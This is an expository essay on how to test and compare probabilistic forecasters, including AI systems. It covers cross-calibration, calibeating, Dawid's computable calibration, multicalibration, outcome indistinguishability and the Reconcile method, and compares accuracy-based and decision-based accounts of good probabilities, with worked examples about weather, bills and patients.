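*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) presents a cross-calibration test, which makes manipulation harder by testing forecasters against each other. The test groups events by the pair of forecasts they received. If one expert repeatedly gives a 40% probability that unemployment will rise while another gives 30%, how often it rises in those periods can't match both forecasts.

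The forecasters from the first section who looked only at the sky or only at the barometer show how much this adds. Each was perfectly calibrated over 400 days.

| Sky forecast | Barometer forecast | Days | Share with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 100 | 80% |
| 65% | 35% | 100 | 50% |
| 35% | 65% | 100 | 50% |
| 35% | 35% | 100 | 20% |

Neither forecaster matches the frequency in any row, so both fail. Someone who reads both instruments and says 80%, 50%, 50% and 20% would pass against either of them.

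Feinberg and Stewart prove that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass their test, whatever the other forecasters do. An ignorant forecaster can pass alongside such an expert only by staying close to the expert's forecasts from some point on. Any given strategy fails to do this for all but a topologically small set of true distributions.

However, the test needs far more forecasts than anyone will ever have about legislation. Even with probabilities sorted into just five intervals, there are 25 pairs to check, and some of them rarely occur. Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, simulated a forecaster who always named the interval containing the true probability. This forecaster passed in only 11% of the simulations with 10,000 forecasts, and in 85% with a million.

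Comparing forecasters helps only if they disagree and one of them is good. Two copies of an AI system that always gave the same answer would face a test no stricter than ordinary calibration. Foster and Vohra cite a result by Olszewski and Sandroni that, if no real expert is present, ignorant forecasters can all pass a comparative test without coordinating. A stricter test by Feinberg and Stewart almost never lets two ignorant forecasters pass together, but some real experts fail it.

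### Beating a forecaster by its calibration error

Foster and Hart's other answer is to consider refinement as well. In the first section, relabeling a forecaster's 70% days as 40% days removed its calibration error, but only in retrospect. Foster and Hart show that an imitator can do almost as well while the forecasts are still coming in. Whenever the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, the imitator looks up how often it rained on earlier days with that forecast and gives that frequency instead.

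In the long run, the imitator beats the original forecaster's Brier score by at least that forecaster's full calibration score, which is why the method is called "calibeating". If rain follows 40% of the 70% forecasts, the improvement on those days averages about (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09. Learning the frequencies adds a little to the imitator's score. With 11 possible forecasts, it adds at most 11(ln *t* + 1)/*t* after *t* days, or about 0.011 after 10,000 days. The method involves no randomizing and works on any sequence.

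The imitator removes the calibration error by keeping records, but it relies on the original forecaster's sorting of the days, which is the part that takes expertise. The refinement score measures that sorting, but it needs many forecasts at each value. A forecaster who never repeats a number has only one day in each group and so gets a meaningless score of zero.

The scoring rule can also determine which of two calibrated forecasters is more refined. Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days and both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. One says 80% on half the days and 20% on the other half. The other is certain, and right, on 30 days and says 50% on the remaining 70. The first has the better Brier score (0.160 against 0.175), but the second has the better log loss (0.485 against 0.500). In their 2026 paper, Foster and Hart prove that a method which calibeats a forecaster under the Brier score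 may fail to do so under another proper score. Calibration depends less on the choice of score, because if the ordinary calibration error goes to zero, so does the calibration error under every bounded proper score.

### Paying for the ability to find out

*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023, revised 2026) treats expertise as a forecaster's ability to find things out, and tests for it with a contract instead of a track record. Suppose one theory gives a drug a 75% chance of success in a trial and another gives it 25%. An expert can run a pilot study that points to the right theory three times out of four, but a charlatan can't. The client offers $390 to anyone who will name the less likely result and pay the client $800 if that result happens.

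A charlatan who thinks both theories equally likely expects to pay $400, so he declines. An expert with the same opinion can spend, say, $50 on the pilot study, which cuts the risk of the penalty from 1/2 to 3/8 and the expected payment to $300. That leaves an expected profit of $40. But a charlatan who is confident in one of the theories will still accept the contract. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter every charlatan, and that if experts can't learn anything new, such a contract can't deter any charlatans.

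### What a good record is evidence for

The news site FiveThirtyEight gave a 10% probability in 107,962 forecasts, and the events happened 9% of the time. Foster and Hart reproduce this record and say that such good calibration is unsurprising because it is so easy to achieve. They don't suggest that the site's forecasters deliberately balance old errors against new ones.

A forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can easily be calibrated only with feedback, because the procedure that achieves this uses each outcome to make the next forecast. An AI system that answers 500 questions in one sitting gets no feedback, so it would give the same forecasts whether every answer turned out to be yes or every answer turned out to be no, and it can't be calibrated in both cases. A good record on such a test therefore shows some knowledge of the subject, though perhaps only of how often events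 of that kind happen.

A bad record is often more informative than a good one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied political and economic pundits, and Foster and Vohra quote his finding that optimists gave probabilities of 65% to rosy scenarios that happened only 15% of the time, while pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that happened about 12% of the time. We can see that something was wrong without knowing the true probability of any of those events, and a forecaster with feedback could have corrected much of it by keeping a tally.

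A good record is mainly evidence that a forecaster's probabilities match how often events happen on questions like the past ones. If an AI system's 70% forecasts about legislation have come true about 70% of the time, 70% is a sensible starting point for the bill. But another system with an equally good record might give it 40%, just as the sky and barometer forecasters disagreed about the same day. Calibration gives no reason to prefer either number. To choose between the systems, a user would have to compare their scores on the same questions, or look at how often bills passed when the two systems disagreed in this way.

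## Judging forecasts by the tests they survive

If one AI system gives a bill a 70% chance of passing and another gives it 40%, the share of bills that passed after similar disagreements can match at most one of the two numbers. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, built a theory of probability on such comparisons. He proved that forecasters who pass every test of a certain sort must end up agreeing, and proposed treating the numbers they agree on as "correct objective probability forecasts". The theory does not rely on physical chance or an ideal reasoner.

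### Every selection a program could make

The tests are the same checks on selected days that Dawid's coherent forecaster was certain she would pass. A selection rule must select each day before its weather is known. A forecaster passes if the gap between its average forecast on the selected days and the share of those days with rain shrinks to zero in the long run, or if the rule selects only finitely many days. A forecaster that passes for every rule a computer program could carry out is *computably calibrated*.

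Suppose a program can compute the forecasts of two forecasters, who give rain on day *k* the probabilities *pₖ* and *qₖ*. Dawid proved that if both are computably calibrated on the same weather, then *pₖ* − *qₖ* goes to zero.

To sketch the proof, suppose *pₖ* were more than 10 points above *qₖ* on infinitely many days. A program could compute both forecasts each evening and select exactly those days. On the selected days, the average of the *p*'s would always be more than 10 points above the average of the *q*'s. But both averages must approach the share of selected days with rain, so they must also approach each other, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for any gap, however small, and in either direction.

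The cross-calibration test makes the same comparison, but it has to test both forecasters together. Here each forecaster takes the tests alone, and the tests already include a comparison with every computable rival.

Dawid calls this kind of result Jeffreys's law, after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, who wrote in 1938 that scientific disagreements tend to disappear as data accumulate. If no amount of data can separate two theories, their predictions end up the same, so there is no need to choose between them. *Convergence of opinions* (2023) proves a version for two forecasters who, at every step, give probabilities for the whole infinite future. Either the outcomes discredit at least one of them or their forecasts converge. An older theorem by Blackwell and Dubins had required the two to agree beforehand about which events have probability zero.

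### The information base

To be fair to a forecaster, a selection rule may use any information the forecaster has, but nothing else. For example, the forecaster who looked only at the sky said 65% on cloudy days with steady pressure, and it rained on half of those days. If the information base contains only the sky, no permitted rule can pick out the days with steady pressure, and 65% is the right forecast for every cloudy day. If it also contains the barometer reading, a rule can pick out those days, the sky forecaster fails the test, and the right forecast for them is 50%.

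The theorem therefore gives one set of objective numbers for each information base. Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, calls the resulting idea of physical probability "fundamentally relativistic".

Dawid's later essay on individual risk discusses the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which sorts offenders into nine categories. If the category is all a forecaster knows about each person, the only forecasts that pass are the actual reoffending rates of the nine categories. Somebody still has to decide what goes into the information base, so the reference class problem remains, but people can argue about that decision openly. Dawid suggests that a statute could list the characteristics a court's risk assessment should consider. An offender could appeal on the ground that the list omitted something relevant, but would have to argue for including it. A longer list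 allows sharper forecasts but makes them harder to validate.

### Weather that defeats every program

Dawid's theorem guarantees that forecasters who pass will agree, but not that any forecaster will pass. In 1985 the statistician Mark Schervish showed that there are uncountably many weather sequences on which every computable forecaster fails. They fail even a crude test that checks the days with a forecast of 50% or more separately from the days with a lower forecast.

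To see how this could happen, imagine a list of all computable forecasters. For a long stretch, it snows exactly when forecaster 1 says less than 50%, until its average error on the high or the low forecasts is at least 25 points. Then the weather does the same to forecaster 2, then to forecaster 1 again, then to 2 and 3, and so on. Every forecaster on the list meets infinitely many of these stretches, so its record never recovers for good. (As with Solomonoff's full mixture, no program could write out the list.)

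Schervish concluded that "noncalibrability is as much the normal state as calibrability". Dawid replied that noncalibrable sequences are intuitively sparse, because every computable and coherent forecaster gives the set of them probability zero. Belot disputes this in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*. By topologists' standard for large and small sets, the sequences on which every program fails to be calibrated are the typical ones. After any finite record, however good, the weather can continue in a way that ruins it.

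Neither side's way of measuring seems decisive. Dawid's probabilities come from forecasters who are certain of their own calibration, however good or bad they are, and the topological standard doesn't measure probability. It remains unclear how likely the actual weather is to go against each program's forecasts in turn, and Belot grants that calibration in the infinite limit is remote from practical questions. But Schervish's objection shows that the "correct" forecasts may not exist for a given sequence. Dawid accepts this, and adds that even where they exist, no computable procedure can find them.

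The tests also miss some bad forecasts. Jean Ville showed in 1939 that a sequence can pass as fair coin tosses under all these selection rules even though the 1s never outnumber the 0s at any point. Real tosses would not behave like that, but a forecaster who says 50% throughout still passes. In *Prequential Randomness*, Vovk and Shen develop a stricter test that Dawid had sketched. A gambler starts with $1 and bets at the forecaster's odds without ever going into debt, and the forecasts fail if some strategy that an algorithm can approximate makes the gambler's wealth grow without limit. Vovk and Shen prove that forecasts pass exactly when there is a probability model that would have issued them and under which the outcomes look typical. An evaluator therefore loses nothing by ignoring the model behind the forecasts, which helps when that model is a neural network nobody can interpret.

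### Many groups at once

No evaluator has an infinite sequence or time to run every program. In 2018 Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a finite requirement called **multicalibration**. The evaluator chooses a collection of groups, which may overlap, and the predictor must be approximately calibrated within each one. If it gives some members of a group a 70% chance of an event, the event must happen to about 70% of them, and the same applies to every other probability it gives.

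In an invented example of what ordinary calibration can miss, an AI system gives each of 200 bills a 70% chance of passing. Half the bills come from the government and half from individual legislators.

| Group | Bills given 70% | Passed | Share passed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bills | 100 | 90 | 90% | 20 points too low |
| Individual legislators' bills | 100 | 50 | 50% | 20 points too high |
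| All bills | 200 | 140 | 70% | None |

The errors cancel, so the calibration curve looks perfect. Saying 90% and 50% instead would lower the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17.

Under a weaker requirement, called multi-accuracy, only the average forecast in each group has to match the share of events that happen. Suppose a system gives 60% to half the bills in a group and 80% to the other half, but 80% of the first half pass and 60% of the second. The system is accurate on average for the group, since both averages are 70%, but it is not calibrated within the group.

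A forecast can be calibrated for each group and still be wrong where groups overlap. Suppose the system gives each of 400 bills a 70% chance of passing, with 100 bills for each combination of two chambers and two subjects. Of the tax bills, 85 pass in the lower chamber and 55 in the upper. Of the health bills, 55 pass in the lower chamber and 85 in the upper. The forecast is exactly right for each chamber and each subject, but off by 15 percentage points for every combination of the two. To detect this, an evaluator has to include the combinations in the list of groups.

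Multicalibration needs only modestly more data as the number of groups grows, and medical researchers have used it to improve predictions for individual patients. But with a finite list of groups, multicalibrated models no longer have to agree. Roth and colleagues point out that two models can be multicalibrated on the same large collection of groups and still give many individuals very different predictions.

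### Real outcomes and simulated ones

A more general approach borrows an idea from cryptography, where a sequence passes for random if no efficient program can distinguish it from a truly random one. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to forecasts. We use a predictor's probabilities to simulate outcomes. If it gives a patient a 70% chance of surviving five years, we toss a coin that lands on "survives" 70% of the time. The predictor passes if the tests can't distinguish these simulated outcomes from the real ones.

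More exactly, draw a person *i* at random from the population. Let *o* be the real outcome, let *õ* be an outcome simulated with the predictor's probability for that person, and let a tester *A* be a program that answers 1 or 0. The predictor *p* satisfies **outcome indistinguishability** for a collection of testers, up to an error ε, if every tester in the collection satisfies

|Pr[*A*(*i*, *o*; *p*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*i*, *õ*; *p*) = 1]| ≤ ε.

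In words, each tester says 1 almost equally often whether it sees real outcomes or simulated ones.

In the example with 200 bills, suppose a tester outputs 1 if a bill came from the government and passed. With real outcomes, it outputs 1 for 45% of the bills, since half the bills are the government's and 90% of those pass. With outcomes simulated at 70%, it outputs 1 for 35% of them. The predictor therefore fails for any ε below 0.10. A tester that outputs 1 whenever a bill passes would not detect the difference, because it outputs 1 for 70% of the bills in both cases.

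The strictness of the definition also depends on what testers are allowed to see of the predictor. Dwork and colleagues describe four levels of access and imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival.

| Level | What the board receives |
|---|---|
| No access | Patients' files with real or simulated outcomes |
| Sample access | The same, with the program's prediction for each of those patients |
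| Oracle access | The same, and the right to ask for predictions about any other patient, real or invented |
| Code access | The same, and the program's full code |

When the groups and testers are suitably matched, passing the tests with no access amounts to multi-accuracy, and passing them with sample access amounts to multicalibration. Dwork and colleagues prove that at both levels there is always a passing predictor whose size grows only in proportion to the size of the testers and to 1/ε², however complicated the real process is.

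This changes when testers have oracle access, which lets them ask the predictor about other cases. Suppose the outcomes in one block of cases encode the answers to an easy mathematical problem, those in the next block encode the answers to a harder one, and so on. A tester can check an answer in a hard block by asking the predictor several questions from the easier block below, without solving the hard problem itself. To pass every test, the predictor has to solve even the hardest problem. Assuming that a well-studied counting problem about networks is as hard as researchers believe, Dwork and colleagues prove that for some processes no efficient predictor can pass, even though every tester is simple.

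"Outcome Indistinguishability" concludes that auditors can run much stronger tests on the risk-scoring programs used in many American courts if they can put their own questions to the program (oracle access) than if they see only its past predictions. The same should hold for AI forecasters, and anyone who can send a language model new questions already has the equivalent of oracle access.

### What the definition assumes about nature

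The definition compares the predictor's outcomes with nature's, without assuming that nature's outcomes are governed by chance. Dwork and colleagues write of a probability *p*\* that nature assigns to each person, but they allow every *p*\* to be 0 or 1, and no tester ever sees it. They also consider a definition in which testers must be unable to tell the predictor's probabilities from the *p*\* values themselves. They find this too demanding, because only a predictor close to *p*\* could pass, and nobody can observe *p*\*.

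Their own definition doesn't require predictions to be close to *p*\*. Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and the other half are certain to die, but no efficient test can tell which are which. A predictor that gives everyone a 50% chance passes, although it is 50 percentage points away from *p*\* for every patient. The 10% forecast for an uncomputed digit of pi was good for much the same reason.

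The account doesn't require individual chances, but it does require more than observed outcomes. If a list of 1,000 past patients replaced nature's distribution, a predictor that had memorized the list would pass every test by giving survivors 100% and the others 0%, but it would be useless for the next patient. Testers need fresh cases to expose it, and success on those cases is relevant to the next patient only if she comes from the same population. The distribution in the definition represents that assumption, which is far weaker than a belief in physical chances. The assumption is reasonable for a hospital whose patients change slowly, but less so for legislation, since an election can change which bills pass. Dawid's theorem doesn't assume a population because it follows a single sequence of events, but its conclusion applies only in the infinite limit.

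### Reconciling two models

If multicalibrated models can disagree about individuals, a patient whose risk is 20% on one model and 60% on another has reason to complain. Roth and colleagues' method, Reconcile, turns the disagreement into a test. Users choose ε, how large a difference must be to matter, and α, the share of the population that may remain in dispute. Reconcile then repeats these steps.

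1. Find everyone on whom the models differ by more than ε. If they make up less than α of the population, stop.
2. Divide these people according to which model gives the higher probability. At least one of the two groups contains α/2 of the population or more.
3. Compare each model's average forecast in each group with the share of people there who had the outcome. Within a group, the models' averages are at least ε apart, so at least one of them must be off by ε/2 or more.
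4. Take the worst of these errors, weighting its square by the size of the group, and shift that model's forecasts for everyone in the group by the amount of the error.

Shifting the forecasts for a share μ of the population by their average error Δ lowers the model's Brier score by exactly μΔ². Each round therefore lowers a model's score by at least (α/2)(ε/2)² = αε²/8, or half that after the rounding the method also needs. Since a Brier score can't fall below zero, there can be at most 16(*B*₁ + *B*₂)/(αε²) rounds, where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the models' starting scores.

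The sky and barometer forecasters make a good trial. Here ε is 10 points, α is 5%, and the rounding is left out.

| Days (100 of each) | Share with rain | Sky forecast | Barometer forecast | Both after Reconcile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud, falling pressure | 80% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Cloud, steady pressure | 50% | 65% | 35% | 50% |
| Clear, falling pressure | 50% | 35% | 65% | 50% |
| Clear, steady pressure | 20% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

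Four shifts of 15 points bring the two into complete agreement, and both Brier scores improve from 0.2275 to about 0.216. Someone who reads both instruments would score 0.205. The reconciled forecasters remain 15 points wrong on half the days, because they agreed about those days from the start and Reconcile looks only where models disagree. Roth and colleagues say plainly that they guarantee agreement and not truth. (An algorithm called Merge, by Sumegha Garg and colleagues, adjusts the forecasts for every pair of values the two models give. It would find the 80% and the 20% as well.)

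Machine-learning researchers often find equally accurate models that disagree about many individuals. Roth and colleagues explain that this happens when everyone insists on one type of model, such as a small decision tree. A model that reconciles two others may be of a different type from both. If someone then proposes another model, the reconciliation can be repeated, and Roth and colleagues show how one fixed dataset can be used for a very large number of such challenges.

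Roth and colleagues' guarantee covers almost everyone, but it may not cover Kasey, an imaginary man among the 1% of people on whom two reconciled models still differ. They can say nothing about his true probability. They reply that such people are few enough for an institution to send their cases to a panel of experts, or to use whichever forecast is more favorable to them. Nearly equal probabilities can also lead to different decisions if a cutoff lies between them. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an extension by Du and colleagues that also makes the models agree on the best action for each person.

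### Choosing tests for one bill

All these methods depend on a choice of tests. Dawid's theorem avoids the choice by including every computable rule, but that means there are infinitely many tests. With any shorter list, forecasts can be wrong in a way that no test on the list detects. Passing also doesn't prove that a forecaster knows the subject, because an ignorant forecaster who gets feedback can pass.

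The data soon run out as well. Roth and colleagues call their requirement remarkably small because it doesn't depend on how complicated the models are. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is 1/(α³ε²) fresh cases, or 800,000 for the values in the weather example. That guarantee covers the worst case, and an easy dispute will need far fewer. An insurer might have 800,000 cases, but no legislature has ever voted on that many bills. Finer groups make the problem worse, since twenty yes-or-no facts about a bill allow more than a million combinations.

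Agreement in the limit does not constrain any particular forecast. A computably calibrated forecaster could change its answer about our bill from 70% to 5% and remain computably calibrated, because one day makes no difference to an infinite average. For actual cases, Dawid says only that we can have "some limited confidence" in a forecaster's next number if it has passed a suitable battery of finite tests. That may not be enough for everyone who has to act on a forecast. *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024) notes that several different predictors can all be outcome indistinguishable, but doctors may have to show in court that the available information allowed no better decision than the one they made.

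Still, someone who has to choose between 70% and 40% for the bill can look up earlier bills on which the two systems gave those forecasts. If 11 of 20 such bills passed, the 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 33% to 77%, which rules out neither forecast. If 110 of 200 passed, the interval runs from about 48% to 62%, which rules out both, and Reconcile would move each system's forecast to 55%. But perhaps 40 of the 200 bills came up in an election year, as this one does, and only 12 of those passed. Anyone who thought to check this would have good reason to move the forecast again, to about 30%.

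## Accuracy, betting and usefulness for decisions

Someone who moves a forecast for the bill from 55% to 30% after checking what happened in election years must think 30% is better. The tests in the previous section show when forecasts fail, but not what a forecaster that passes has achieved. Perhaps its probabilities match how often things happen, are close to the truth, lead to good decisions, or set fair odds for a bet. Philosophers and computer scientists have used each of these aims as the basis for an account of good probabilities, and none of these accounts requires a reference predictor.

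### Opinions that match frequencies

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in *Calibration: A Frequency Justification for Personal Probability* (1983) that the purpose of our opinions is to indicate actual frequencies. He asks whether an opinion is reasonable and whether it is vindicated. A decision to see a play, for example, is reasonable if it made sense given the reviews you had read and the money you had, and it is vindicated if the performance turns out to be good. Truth vindicates an ordinary belief, and on his view calibration vindicates a set of probabilities. Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, quotes Caie's starting point, that calibration is a "good-making feature" of a person's opinions.

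We can judge whether a person's opinions are reasonable before we know whether they will be vindicated. Van Fraassen proposes, as a minimal requirement, that the opinions must not rule out vindication in advance. Suppose a forecaster in Toronto gives a 1/5 chance of precipitation today because the almanac reports precipitation on about one day in five. She then looks at the cold, overcast December sky and gives a 1/3 chance of snow. Consider any set of days for which she would give the same two figures. Snow is a kind of precipitation, so precipitation must be at least as frequent as snow on those days. But her figure for snow is 2/15 higher than her figure for precipitation, so at least one of them must differ from the actual frequency by at least 1/15, or about 7 percentage points, whatever the weather.

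Van Fraassen proved that all incoherent sets of probabilities, and only those, have this defect. If a set is coherent, we can always bring its calibration error as close to zero as we want by imagining enough cases like the real ones. This gives forecasters a reason to obey the laws of probability that doesn't involve bets. But it gives them little other guidance, which Van Fraassen accepts, writing that "Rationality is only bridled irrationality." A forecaster can give the bill a 70% chance of passing or a 5% chance, as long as the probabilities of passing and failing add up to 100%.

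Hájek's objection to identifying probabilities with actual frequencies also applies here. A coin tossed only once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair or biased it is. Likewise, if an AI system never forecast anything except the bill, only a forecast of 0% or 100% could match the frequency. Van Fraassen added the imaginary cases to avoid this problem. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, calls the assumption behind them very strong and rather ad hoc. It is hard to see why a rational opinion about one bill has to fit an imaginary set of similar bills.

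Joyce also thinks that calibration is a poor measure of how well opinions fit the world, and gives an example with four statements, two of them true. This version of the table adds the names and the Brier scores.

| Statement | Cautious | Nearly right | Lopsided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (true) | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Second (true) | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Third (false) | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Fourth (false) | 50% | 0% | 50% |
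| Calibration score | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.13 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.13 |

The cautious person is perfectly calibrated but far from the truth, like the forecaster in the first section who always said 50%. Worse, people can improve their calibration by ignoring evidence. Suppose the lopsided person has strong evidence for the first two statements and then learns that exactly two of the four are true. They should lower the last two probabilities to nearly zero. But they could guarantee perfect calibration by leaving those two alone and lowering the first two to 50%, which would worsen their Brier score from 0.13 to 0.25.

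Van Fraassen could reply that he never made calibration the only aim. He notes that the Brier score rewards informative forecasts as well as calibrated ones, and compares these two aims to a scientist's wish for theories that are both bold and true. The reply is fair, but he would be conceding that calibration alone can't play the role of truth.

### Closeness to the truth

Joyce's own standard is the truth, coded 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Joyce treats a probability as an estimate of this value, so 70% can be a good probability even though it can never equal 0 or 1. The distinction between guesses and estimates comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A guess is right only if it is exact. If you guess that a baseball player will get two hits in his next ten at-bats and he gets three, you are as wrong as if he had got ten. An estimate is better the closer it comes, so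 you might sensibly estimate 3.27 hits to avoid being off by a lot, even though nobody can get 3.27 hits.

The main argument for coherence on this view is that for any incoherent set of estimates, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% probability that the bill will pass and a 20% probability that it will fail. Each penalty below is the average of the two squared errors.

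| Probabilities of passing and failing | Penalty if the bill passes | Penalty if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 20% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The forecaster doesn't need to know anything about the bill to see that 70% and 30% would be better. In general, if the two probabilities add up to 2*d* less than 100%, adding *d* to each lowers the penalty by exactly *d*², whichever way the vote goes. Here *d* is 0.1, so the penalty falls by 0.01. No other pair has a lower penalty than 70% and 30% for both outcomes. If one did, someone who believed 70% would expect a better score from reporting that pair, which is impossible because the Brier score is proper.

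Joyce proves a version of this for any number of statements and for every measure of inaccuracy that meets six conditions. One condition is that moving a single probability closer to the truth always reduces inaccuracy. Under these conditions, for every incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set that is more accurate in every possible world. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has since developed the approach into a general theory in which accuracy is the basic aim of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* covers both the accuracy argument and the calibration argument.

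Joyce wanted to replace the older argument that people with incoherent beliefs can be led to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose them money. That argument shows that incoherence is imprudent, but as its critics said, the prospect of losing money has no bearing on whether a belief is true.

### Two scores, two winners

On the accuracy view, forecasts should be close to the truth, but this doesn't settle how to compare one large error with several moderate ones. Suppose five events all occur. Forecaster A gave each a 50% probability, while Forecaster B gave four of them 99% and the fifth 1%.

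| Forecaster | Mean Brier score | Mean log loss |
|---|---|---|
| A: 50% five times | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| B: 99% four times, 1% once | 0.196 | 0.929 |

B has the better Brier score, but A has the better log loss. Both rules are strictly proper, so strict propriety isn't enough to determine which is more accurate, even though everyone agrees on the outcomes.

A 1989 result by the statistician Mark Schervish explains such disagreements. Consider a user who must decide whether to take a precaution against an event. Taking it needlessly brings a loss of *c*, and failing to take it when it is needed brings a loss of 1 − *c*. Taking the precaution is then the better choice exactly when the event's probability is above the threshold *c*. Schervish showed that every proper score for yes-or-no events amounts to adding up the losses of such users, with some weight *w*(*c*) for each threshold. *Three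 Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) also treats these losses as the building blocks of proper scores.

If the forecast is *q* and the event occurs, the users with thresholds above *q* are the ones who failed to act. Their total loss is

∫ (1 − *c*) *w*(*c*) d*c*, from *c* = *q* to *c* = 1.

If every threshold has the weight 2, this comes to (1 − *q*)², the Brier penalty. If the weight is 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), it comes to −ln *q*, the log loss. When the event doesn't occur, we add up *c* × *w*(*c*) from 0 to *q* instead, and the same weights again give the Brier penalty and the log loss. The Brier score therefore weights all thresholds equally, while log loss gives very large weight to users who act on very small probabilities or only on near certainty.

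In the example, imagine that the events are floods in five valleys and that each user has to decide whether to evacuate.

| User's threshold | Valleys evacuated on A's forecasts | Valleys evacuated on B's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 5 | 4 |
| 80% | 0 | 4 |
| 99.5% | 0 | 0 |

A is better for users with thresholds between 1% and 50%, and B for those with thresholds between 50% and 99%. With the Brier score's weights, A's advantage for the first group totals 0.73 and B's advantage for the second totals 1.00, so B scores better overall. With log loss's weights, the totals are 3.91 and 2.73, so A scores better. Someone in charge of evacuations would presumably have a low threshold and should prefer A.

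Joyce allows for some disagreement of this kind by treating accuracy as a vague idea. He counts something as a fact about accuracy only if all reasonable measures agree on it. The verdict on the incoherent forecaster holds up well by this standard, since changing 60% and 20% to 70% and 30% also lowers the average log loss whether the bill passes (from 0.367 to 0.357) or fails (from 1.263 to 1.204). The comparison of A and B holds up badly unless we can rule out one of the scores. Joyce's conditions do exclude log loss, because it becomes infinite when someone gives a true statement a probability of zero. But a flood planner might reasonably want an extreme penalty for that mistake, and it is hard to see how we could use the idea of truth to show that the planner is wrong.

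### An umbrella and a hundred days

If the choice of score depends on what users do with forecasts, we could start from their decisions instead, as Höltgen (2024) does in *Practical foundations for probability*. He views a probability as the output of a method, not a property of the event. He argues that such outputs are useful when they are calibrated on the sets of events that matter to a decision, meaning that the probabilities in each set add up to the number of events in it that occur.

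His example is a person deciding each day whether to take an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day loses 1 unit, getting wet without one loses 3, and the other two cases lose nothing. If the probability of rain is *p*, the expected loss is 1 − *p* with the umbrella and 3*p* without it. Taking it is better when 1 − *p* is less than 3*p*, so the threshold is a 25% chance of rain. Here is an invented record of 100 days.

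| Forecast | Days | Days with rain | Umbrella? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | No | 12 |
| 20% | 30 | 6 | No | 18 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | Yes | 10 |
| 80% | 10 | 8 | Yes | 2 |

The total loss is 42. Always carrying the umbrella would have led to a loss of 72, and never carrying it to a loss of 84. Thresholds of 15% and 60% would have led to losses of 48 and 62. Because the forecasts are calibrated, the person could have calculated all these totals in advance from the forecasts alone. Höltgen proves this in general, and concludes that maximizing expected utility is a sensible policy when the forecasts are calibrated on the right sets. Most decision theories simply assume that it is sensible.

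This person needs less than ordinary calibration. Suppose it had rained on 7 of the days with a 10% forecast and on only 3 of those with a 20% forecast. The calibration curve would look bad, since rain would have been more common after the lower forecast. But this person leaves the umbrella at home in both cases. The forecasts for those 70 days still add up to 10, the number of days it rained, and the total cost is still 42. The same forecasts would serve a photographer with delicate equipment and a threshold of 15% much worse, because the photographer would cover the equipment on the drier group of days and leave it exposed on the wetter one.

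A constant forecast of 28% would also have been calibrated, but the person would then have carried the umbrella every day, at a cost of 72.

A past record is some evidence that a method will stay calibrated. Suppose a method's probabilities are 20 points too high on average over a large population of cases. A bound derived by Höltgen implies that fewer than 0.4% of all possible samples of 500 cases would show an average excess below 5 points. The bound helps only if future cases resemble draws from the same population, the assumption that made legislation a difficult case in the previous section.

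The number of sets that matter also grows quickly. If getting wet is worse on windy days, or on the day of a wedding, the forecasts must be calibrated on those days too. For someone who wants to compare every possible combination of 100 daily choices, only perfect forecasts would be good enough. And a patient choosing a treatment for breast cancer may never face another decision as important, so there is no set of decisions over which her gains and losses could average out. Höltgen suggests that it may be sensible to avoid risk more in such cases. He also cites Peirce, who thought that reasoning with probabilities when there are few trials requires us to care about the whole community and not only ourselves, which may suit a hospital better than the patient.

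### What users can trust

Derr and colleagues find two main reasons in the literature for calling calibrated forecasts trustworthy. One is **self-realization**, which means that forecasts match observed frequencies. The other is **precise loss estimation**, which means that users can work out from the forecasts how much they will lose by acting on them.

The umbrella example illustrates the second reason. An insurer who trusted the forecasts could cover the person's losses for a daily premium equal to the expected cost, such as 0.3 units on a day with a 10% forecast. Over the 100 days, the insurer would collect and pay out 42 units. The insurer would also break even with the constant 28% forecast, but the premium would be 0.72 units a day, so forecasts can be trustworthy without necessarily being useful.

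For yes-or-no events, Derr and colleagues prove that the two reasons lead to the same requirement, as long as the forecaster uses only finitely many values. Such a forecaster is calibrated in the ordinary sense exactly when its loss estimates are right for every user with a simple threshold. For other kinds of forecast, the two reasons can lead to different requirements. Suppose the temperature averages 1 degree in one town and 0 in another, and the average squared temperature is 2 in both. A forecaster predicts 0 for the first town and 1 for the second, and estimates that its expected squared errors are 2 and 3. These error estimates are right, even though both predictions are wrong.

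Derr and colleagues also describe a real case, the Dropout Early Warning System in Wisconsin's public schools. It gives each student a probability of graduating on time and sorts students into high, medium and low risk. The probabilities don't match the graduation rates, either for each predicted value or on average within each category. But students in the high-risk category do graduate less often than the others, so the label is accurate in that sense. Whether officials can estimate the loss from putting students in the wrong category depends on how they measure that loss. Derr and colleagues conclude that there seems to be no single right definition of calibration, and that people have to choose one for their particular problem.

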